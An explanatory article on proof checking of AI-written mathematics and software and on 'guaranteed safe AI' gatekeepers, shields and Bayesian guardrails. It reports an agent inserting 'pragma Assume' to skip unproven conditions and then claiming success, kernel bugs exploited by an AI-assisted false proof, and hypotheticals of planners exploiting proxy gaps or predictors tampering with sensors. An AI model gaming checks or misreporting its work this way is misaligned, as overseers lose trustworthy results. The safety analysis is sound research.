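
Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results that Buzzard counted as having Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw a paper with Lean code might easily assume that it did.

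### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², then asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean code compiled even though the argument it was supposed to translate was wrong.

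They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with its Lean code. OpenAI had proved that solutions can blow up, meaning that they stop being smooth after a finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order by using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code bound the same pressure term by different methods and get different results.

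Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they object that it doesn't check the paper's own proof. They do not say that this proof is wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up can ignore the difference, but it matters to a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in other work, because Lean never checked that bound.

The mismatch arises because an AI that succeeds whenever Lean accepts a proof of the theorem has no reason to follow the written argument, and has a good reason to abandon it if it contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate all mathematical writing faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity may require solving a problem that no computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare particular passages. ChatGPT took about three minutes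 to describe each of the two mismatches, though the researchers had told it where to look.

### A bug in the checker

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it, but the disproof was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel.

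*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean lets people define types of object in terms of other types, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a helper type. Some parts of the definition could disappear from the helper type, and the kernel then never checked them. Someone could put a badly formed expression in one of those parts and use it to prove the contradiction. Lean's normal interface would have caught the expression, but a program could send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

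Lean's developers recommend rechecking important proofs with other checkers. Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of one such checker, nanoda. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but that version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the badly formed expression. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

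The failure of both checkers led Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the proof checker Isabelle, to argue in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Other systems start from a few axioms and derive complicated kinds of definition from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also doubted that storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck was worthwhile, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

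De Moura replied that the false proof had needed a different bug in each of two programs, so independent checking still worked if people kept both programs up to date. He also reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the AI found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had believed, so they only partly address Paulson's objection. But they do show that the two programs usually fail in different places.

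A second checker helps more against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger flaws in both checkers, than against a hostile author, who can look for a flaw in each and combine them, as in the Collatz file. The checkers also have to be independent. A third checker, lean4lean, reused the official kernel's treatment of these definitions and had the same bug.

Proof can also make the checkers more reliable. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. By this theorem, everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the theorem, so con-leche is not completely independent of that kernel. But a false proof could get past both only if the official kernel had accepted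 a bad proof about con-leche and con-leche contained a matching error.

Con-leche could still give a wrong result because of bugs in the software that compiles and runs it. So Joachim Breitner, who supervised the project, had AI translate it from Lean into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

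Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried AI agents might secretly exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. He had not yet seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to.

### Failures outside the proof

A sound checker and a correct theorem do not protect the rest of a program. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of its main theorems says that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it says nothing about how well lean-zip compresses.)

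In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Claude spent a weekend trying to break the program. The author had removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might have given up early if it knew the program was verified. More than 105 million fuzz tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. A 64-bit computer wraps round to 0 after 2^64 − 1, as Hoare's toy machine did after 3. So if n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more than that into the space. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug. The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, which had not been verified. If a file gave its own size as several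 exabytes, the code accepted the figure without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory, and crashed.

The post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, the verified C compiler, by Yang and colleagues. They found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end. seL4 shows the same pattern, which is good evidence that verification works where people apply it, but also suggests that attackers should look for bugs in the unverified parts.

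Code outside the kernel can also mislead people about what Lean has proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue ticks that normally mean Lean has accepted it. The cause was a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a piece of text.

### Defects that survived proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives unusually detailed examples of verified code that was still wrong. AI agents wrote about 78,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for verification, and SPARK's prover proved 49,280 conditions. Philipp gave high-level advice and reviewed the results but wrote none of this code or its proofs. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand.

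For a few components, including several standard encryption and hashing functions, the agents proved that the code computes the right result. For most others, they proved only that it has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Two defects survived:

- One encryption scheme comes in several sizes, which store different numbers of bits in each coefficient. The agent's code always stored two. This was right for the smallest size, which passed the official test examples, but the examples for larger sizes failed.
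- In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, each key is a hash of four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The initial handshake succeeded because it did not use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.

Both proofs were correct, but neither specification required the property that failed. The SSH case also shows why it helps to test against software that somebody else wrote, because two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and communicated without errors. The agent also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp warns that an agent can build the same wrong assumption into its code and its tests.

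A proof about a program's results can't show whether the program's running time reveals a secret key. Philipp therefore used separate tools to measure the timing of some components. The agents could use these measurements to improve the code, but the measurements are only tests, not proofs.

In an early attempt at another encryption scheme, the agent could not prove some of the required conditions. It inserted "pragma Assume", SPARK's equivalent of Dafny's "assume" command, and reported success. Philipp noticed this and forbade it. The agent then switched off proof for many parts of the code. Philipp could not ban that completely, because code that communicates with the operating system sometimes needs it, so he relied on written instructions and human review. The prover worked as designed throughout, but the rule for success was flawed because it let the agent choose what the prover would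 check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The checking process had its hardest test in November 2026, when Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No one could have refereed this in the usual way, but within a day the Lean community confirmed that it was correct.

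The statement is short. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version is one short definition, which in ordinary notation reads:

```
For every complex number s, if
    ζ(s) = 0,
    s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and
    s ≠ 1,
then the real part of s is 1/2.
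```

The second condition excludes the known zeros. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the condition uses n + 1 to start the list at −2. The false version of Fermat's theorem did not account for 0. The last condition excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement the year before, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof. The statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which could also be wrong. But Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, and a serious error would probably have caused problems in that proof.

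The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions:

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version | Correct |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement | Exact match |
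| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different languages, rechecked it | All accepted it |

Sutherland (2026) ruled out two less obvious tricks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone could fake a proof by declaring its conclusion to be an axiom, so he confirmed that this one used only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone could also supply an altered copy of Mathlib with a different definition of the zeta function, so he compared the Mathlib files with the official ones byte by byte.

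The checkers read an exported file containing only the finished proof, so no program hidden in the source code could interfere with them. This was a sensible precaution. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept an invalid proof if both ran in the same process.

Nanoda took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads, and the newest version of con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because that version did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland did not count this as a rejection.

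Alpöge had expected others to simplify the proof greatly. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted this version too, and that its theorems have exactly the same statements as the original's.

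These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. By November 22 it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove.

### Specifying what software should do

The Riemann hypothesis was almost an ideal case for a proof checker. Its formal statement is one sentence long, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Software specifications are rarely so short or so well agreed on. The specifications for Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, for example, are far longer and cover only some of what users want from a messaging program.

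Intent formalization is the work of turning an informal intention into a formal specification. No formal proof can confirm that the specification matches the intention, as Heiser observed of seL4. A published standard helps because reviewers can compare the specification with it line by line. But for most software, some requirements have never been written down, and people may notice one only when a program violates it.

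People can test a specification by giving it results they know to be wrong and seeing whether it accepts them. Trying 5 as the larger of 2 and 3 would have exposed the weak specification of the maximum. But somebody has to think of the revealing case, and, like the program tests that Dijkstra criticised, these tests cannot show that no other faults remain. The specification for Philipp's SSH program did not include the order of the four values, and nobody noticed the mistake until the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH.

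## How would an AI's actions be proved safe against a model of the world?

Suppose an AI plans routes for a delivery drone. A proof checker can confirm that a route ends at the customer's address and is short enough for the battery, because both facts follow from the route and a map. Whether the drone will hit another aircraft also depends on the wind, the drone's motors and what the other pilot does. Proving anything about collisions therefore requires a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how actions change the world.

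*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out how such proofs might work for AI in general. They point out that without a world model, a specification can restrict only which outputs an AI gives for which inputs, not what happens as a result. They call a family of proposals, including Tegmark and Omohundro's, "guaranteed safe AI" because these aim for a quantitative guarantee about an AI's effects.

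### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model takes a situation and an action, and gives the possible results with their probabilities. Where nobody can justify a single probability, it can give a whole set of them.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. In the formal definition, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an AI's behaviour and a world model. The number could be the probability of a collision.
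- The verifier calculates that number or proves a limit on it. The AI has the guarantee only if the result falls within a permitted range.

Under the definition, the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and should, if possible, overestimate the danger where it can't be exact.

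The AI can remain uninterpretable, because the verifier checks only what the AI proposes. But people have to understand the world model, or they have no reason to trust the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. However, people invented the rules of chess and can write them all down, while nobody has a complete list of rules for what can happen on a city street.

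### A gatekeeper for the drone

A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI's proposed action through only if the verifier accepts it. Suppose the specification for the drone says that the chance of a collision on any flight must be at most 0.001. The AI proposes a route with three segments, and calculations from the world model show that the chance of a collision on each segment is at most 0.0001. The verifier adds these limits:

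```
0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0003
```

The total is below 0.001, so the gatekeeper lets the drone take off. The sum is valid even if the same gust of wind threatens all three segments, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

The AI then proposes a shorter route, with one segment that passes close to a helipad. The calculated upper limit for that segment is 0.002, which is more than the whole flight is allowed. The verifier can't show that the route meets the specification, so the gatekeeper refuses it. The route may still be safe enough, because 0.002 is only an upper limit, and a more detailed calculation might lower it to 0.0005. The total would then be 0.0007, and the gatekeeper would accept the same route.

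A company that flew 1,000 deliveries a day, each just within the limit, could expect about one collision a day, so society might want a limit for the whole fleet. The specification is also incomplete, since it would allow a route past bedroom windows all night.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the drone:

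| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Engineers trust a planner because it did well in training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts each flight |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against known ones | The system proposes models of the wind, and people check that it takes published ones seriously |
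| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Aviation experts check every assumption about wind and traffic |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | Equations of flight come with proved limits on their error |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | The planner never outputs a route longer than 10 km |

Most of the proofs about programs in earlier sections resemble level 5, since whether a list is sorted doesn't depend on the outside world. Level 4 is very ambitious. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

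One system can combine models of different strictness, such as strict physics for its sensors and a weaker model for people. Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier could check every case. But if the system flies a drone and the list includes a pedestrian throwing a stone at the drone, the verifier may reject every route that passes near a pedestrian.

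Specifications fall into eight levels, from none to a complete account of everything people might want. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "don't hurt anyone". At level 3, people write formal rules for a few manageable properties, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft. A level 4 specification is written in logic but uses neural networks to recognise some of its concepts, so it could forbid flying over a crowd and use a network to identify crowds. At level 6, people write comprehensive rules by hand, which would take a great deal of work.

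A simple stand-in for harm may work well until an AI optimises against it. If the rule is to keep a certain distance from aircraft that appear on radar, a planner looking for short routes may favour places where the radar misses aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification for a capable planner may have to be very accurate.

Verifiers also differ in how strong a guarantee they give. The lowest levels are just tests. At level 6, the verifier would cover every case if it ran forever, and at level 8 it can also report how much remains uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a proved upper limit, possibly zero, on the chance of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. Their definition still accepts estimates that become correct only in the long run, and such an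 estimate may be badly wrong when someone relies on it.

### Shields for learning programs

Control engineers have already built gatekeepers for much simpler worlds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one, called a shield, for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn rewards by trying them. The program may have to do something dangerous before it learns not to. A shield prevents this by removing unsafe actions from the program's choices, or by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

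Engineers build a shield as follows:

1. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen over time.
2. They write a simplified model of the surroundings, which lists everything that might happen after each action.
3. An algorithm treats the rules and the model as a game. The surroundings make any move the model allows, and the controller tries never to break a rule. The algorithm finds every position from which the controller can keep this up forever.
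4. The shield permits only those actions that are certain to lead to another such position.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or fill up completely. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1 litres a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If the program opened the valve at 94 litres and nobody used any water, 6 litres could flow in before the valve could close, filling the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

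The program can learn how to save energy within these limits. The engineers do not need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because no safety rule involves energy use. The game has only 602 positions.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield enforces its rules from the start of learning, whatever learning method the program uses. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, under the model, a rule could then be broken whatever the program did afterwards. The shield has to stay in place after training because the program may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

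Both results depend on the model. If the inflow reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow without contradicting the theorem. The algorithm counts any event outside the model as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to work in surroundings the model describes.

### ACAS X

Aircraft are a harder test because they move continuously and two pilots make separate decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor prevented several collisions, but in 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, even though the system had given instructions to both.

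Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, explain why nobody can directly verify ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The system chooses one of 16 instructions, or none, by looking up scores in a table that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters. The table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, so a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

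Researchers instead prove in which situations each instruction is safe, meaning that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and closing at 800 feet a second. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. At the lowest upward acceleration the aviation authority assumes, a quarter of the strength of gravity, the aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The ACAS X specification also allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react. The instruction is therefore safe if the aircraft start at least 9,000 feet apart, because they will still be more than 500 feet apart when the climbing aircraft has gained 100 feet.

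The real proofs use symbols instead of particular speeds and accelerations, so each covers infinitely many encounters and every permitted way of following the instruction. Cleaveland and colleagues checked theirs with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their proofs treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can change course or vertical speed within stated limits, whereas earlier proofs assumed that the other aircraft would fly in a straight line at a constant speed. The new proofs show that a pilot who starts in the safe region always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the other pilot does within those limits. The limits are necessary because a pilot cannot be sure of avoiding a more agile aircraft.

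These theorems show which instructions would be safe, but they do not show that ACAS X always gives safe ones. Someone still has to compare the safe instructions with the ones in the table, which needs a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes two versions of the safe region from the earlier proofs. The first directly requires the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. It is easy to understand and to use in a proof, but slow to check. The second splits the space around the aircraft into cases, and an onboard computer can evaluate it quickly.

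The work was slow even for such a simple model. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), one of the earlier proofs took hundreds of hours of human effort, though a newer method can derive the fast formula automatically from an aircraft's path. Human effort may matter less now that AI can write long proofs. But ACAS X also had a short, agreed definition of danger and well-understood equations of motion, which a general-purpose AI's surroundings lack.

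### Weighing many theories

A shield relies on a single model of its surroundings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked on a variant that considers many possible models, which he calls theories, and weighs them by the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain it with a committee whose members each have a theory of the world that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous could overrule that member, so the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of the danger that any member gives, which can't be too low.

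With enough members, however, somebody will predict disaster from almost any action. So Bengio and colleagues leave out theories that the evidence has made implausible. They start by giving each theory a prior, which is its probability before any evidence, and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. They then rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the plausible set S if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. The bound is:

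```
P(harm | x, true theory, data) ≤ max over τ in S of P(harm | x, τ, data)
```

Here x is the situation and the proposed action, and τ is a theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time if the true theory is among those considered and α is smaller than δ times that theory's prior probability.

In the proof, misleading observations can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the true theory stays in S. The highest estimate in S is then at least as high as the true theory's own estimate.

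For example, suppose that a gatekeeper refuses any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, and that there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 0.1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is about 0.5%, so a gatekeeper that used the average would allow the action. With α at 0.05, the set contains only A and B, the bound is 0.1%, and the gatekeeper would again allow it. With α at 0.004, the set also includes C, so the bound rises to 50% and the gatekeeper would refuse it. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and people wanted 95% confidence, α would have to be below 0.005, so of these two values only 0.004 would carry the guarantee.

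In practice nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, and it may be tiny. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below 0.00000005, so a theory with a one-in-ten-million chance of being right could block an action. The guarantee would still be valid, but the AI might not be allowed to do anything.

Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler bound for data that consist of independent samples from one fixed process. With enough data, the bound requires only the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough. Also, an AI that acts on the world usually changes what it observes next, so its data are not independent.

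One experiment tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, whose average payouts depended on one of 1,024 possible hidden patterns. The machine exploded if any payout was too high, so profit conflicted with safety. A program could make up to 25 pulls, and a guardrail (the paper's word for a gatekeeper) blocked any pull whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a set limit. Across 10,000 runs, a guardrail with α close to zero prevented nearly all explosions, but it blocked almost every pull and the program earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few pulls and explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, which has no such guarantee. For 95% confidence in this experiment, α would have to be below about 0.00005, so the theorem does not cover the settings that let the program earn much.

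Even a guardrail with access to the hidden pattern allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk of explosion per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The method has an advantage when an AI might tamper with the evidence. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another when the sensors record it. The two make the same predictions until someone interferes with the sensors, so earlier data cannot separate them. A small enough α will very probably keep both in the set. If tampering is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

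### Training an honest predictor

These bounds depend on the probabilities of all the theories, which are impossible to calculate for a realistic world. Bengio and colleagues expected that a neural network would have to estimate them. They listed the errors in these estimates as an open problem, including the danger that an AI proposing actions might learn to exploit those errors.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and reject the action if that chance exceeds a threshold. It could also refuse questions with a nearly impossible premise, because its estimates for them might be meaningless.

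But a network that estimates harm might have goals, and underestimate harm to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce such a network. They would label most of the training text as things people said, so that the predictor learns "the author wrote that the bridge is safe" and must infer whether the bridge is safe. Training would reward it for matching the probabilities that follow from the data, and never for what happens after people use its predictions. A guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted probability of harm too much compared with withholding it.

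They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with this guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem is:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of any group that would be dangerous if training had not favoured any of the predictors in it. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any group. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

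The theorem follows from the definitions in a few lines, so the case for safety depends on whether R_shell and C_bad are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions while still predicting well. They argue that C_bad is small because training contains no signal that points towards such predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad instead of proving one. R_shell would also be very hard to measure, because a randomly chosen network almost never predicts well enough to belong to the relevant groups.

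The theorem also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same data, so a hazard the data do not reveal does not count. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents people build around the predictor. If the drone company used this predictor to judge its routes, it would need a separate argument that the drone was safe.

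## What happens to the guarantee when the world model is wrong?

A proof that a drone's route is safe applies to the drone, the wind and the other aircraft as the world model describes them. If the real wind is stronger than the model allows, the proof is still valid, but the drone may crash. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this gap between models and reality long before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI.

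### Program, model and world

On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that proving the station's program correct would have prevented the false alarm.

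Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a simplified model of the world. The Thule specification might have required an alarm whenever the radar received echoes of a certain kind, and the program could have met it. A proof compares the program with the specification, so Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. He wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world, although this is where systems commonly fail. For example, traffic lights that use metal detectors under the road often miss bicycles, and he once saw a light change while a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction. Simulations can't reveal such errors, because programmers build them from models too.

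The software safety specialist Nancy Leveson wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If that is right, unsafe requirements cause far more harm than the coding errors that proofs eliminate.

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. In *Program Verification* (1988), he argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which make physical machines do things. He concluded that no guarantee of a program's performance could be completely reliable, even in theory.

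Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replied that physicists also prove theorems about models. Newton's laws are not exactly right, but they are accurate enough to land a person on the moon. Paulson thought Fetzer's argument worked only against someone who claimed that proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers do not claim this, and they test the kernel's speed, its unverified configurations, and whether its interface is what they intended.

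This reply is convincing for software, largely because engineers build processors to behave like the model, though the match is imperfect. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one such attack, Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until neighbouring cells change their values. Nobody builds the weather, a city or a human body to fit a model, so the comparison with software is of limited help to guaranteed safe AI.

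### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI point out that engineers have long had good reasons to want proofs about physical machines and still don't have them. Companies have spent heavily on driverless cars, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Engineers used formal verification on a landing computer for the Perseverance Mars rover. This showed that the computer's design was free of certain errors, but could not show that the rover would land safely.

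Advocates answer that an approximate model can still greatly improve safety. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people see and dispute them. Both points are fair, but bridge theory works for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule but has a weakness the rules don't cover.

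Another objection is that the worst dangers are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested an AI that would check whether the risk of harm from a proposed DNA sequence was below a set limit. This check would require a model of how molecules cause disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such a proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. By comparison, a human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

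One answer is to prove something narrower, such as that a DNA synthesis machine will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or any sequence without a safety authority's digital signature. The proof would need a model of the machine but not of biology. This is much more practical, but somebody still has to decide which sequences to list or sign, and a newly designed pathogen would not be on the list.

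Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker has to predict that one plan will work, whereas a verifier has to rule out every way of causing harm. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to understand.

The data a model needs may also be very hard to collect. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. But a proof doesn't always need exact data. The aircraft proofs covered every speed within stated limits, so nobody had to know the exact speed. This works when a simple law covers all the cases, but nobody has such a law for how people react to a chatbot's messages.

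Critics also expected that AI would become good at proofs well before it could help much with world models, and that its help would therefore come too late. They were right that proofs would come first, since AI now writes proofs millions of lines long. It can also propose models and look for flaws in them, but someone still has to compare each model with observations, which a proof checker cannot do.

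Finally, a buyer may have a valid proof about a machine but not know whether it applies to the one they bought. Nobody can inspect every transistor, and the user of an online chatbot can't see the computer at all. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that it can no longer pass as the original, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's research programme on guaranteed safe AI, lists this among the programme's open challenges.

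### A plan of a thousand steps

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong and give a simple way to allow for it. Suppose someone has proved that a plan of n steps is safe in the model. Suppose also that, if the model has been right so far, its chance of being wrong at the next step is at most e. The chance that the plan is safe in the real world is then at least

```
(1 − e)^n
```

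| Chance of error per step (e) | Steps (n) | Chance of safety is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.37 |

The real chance may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

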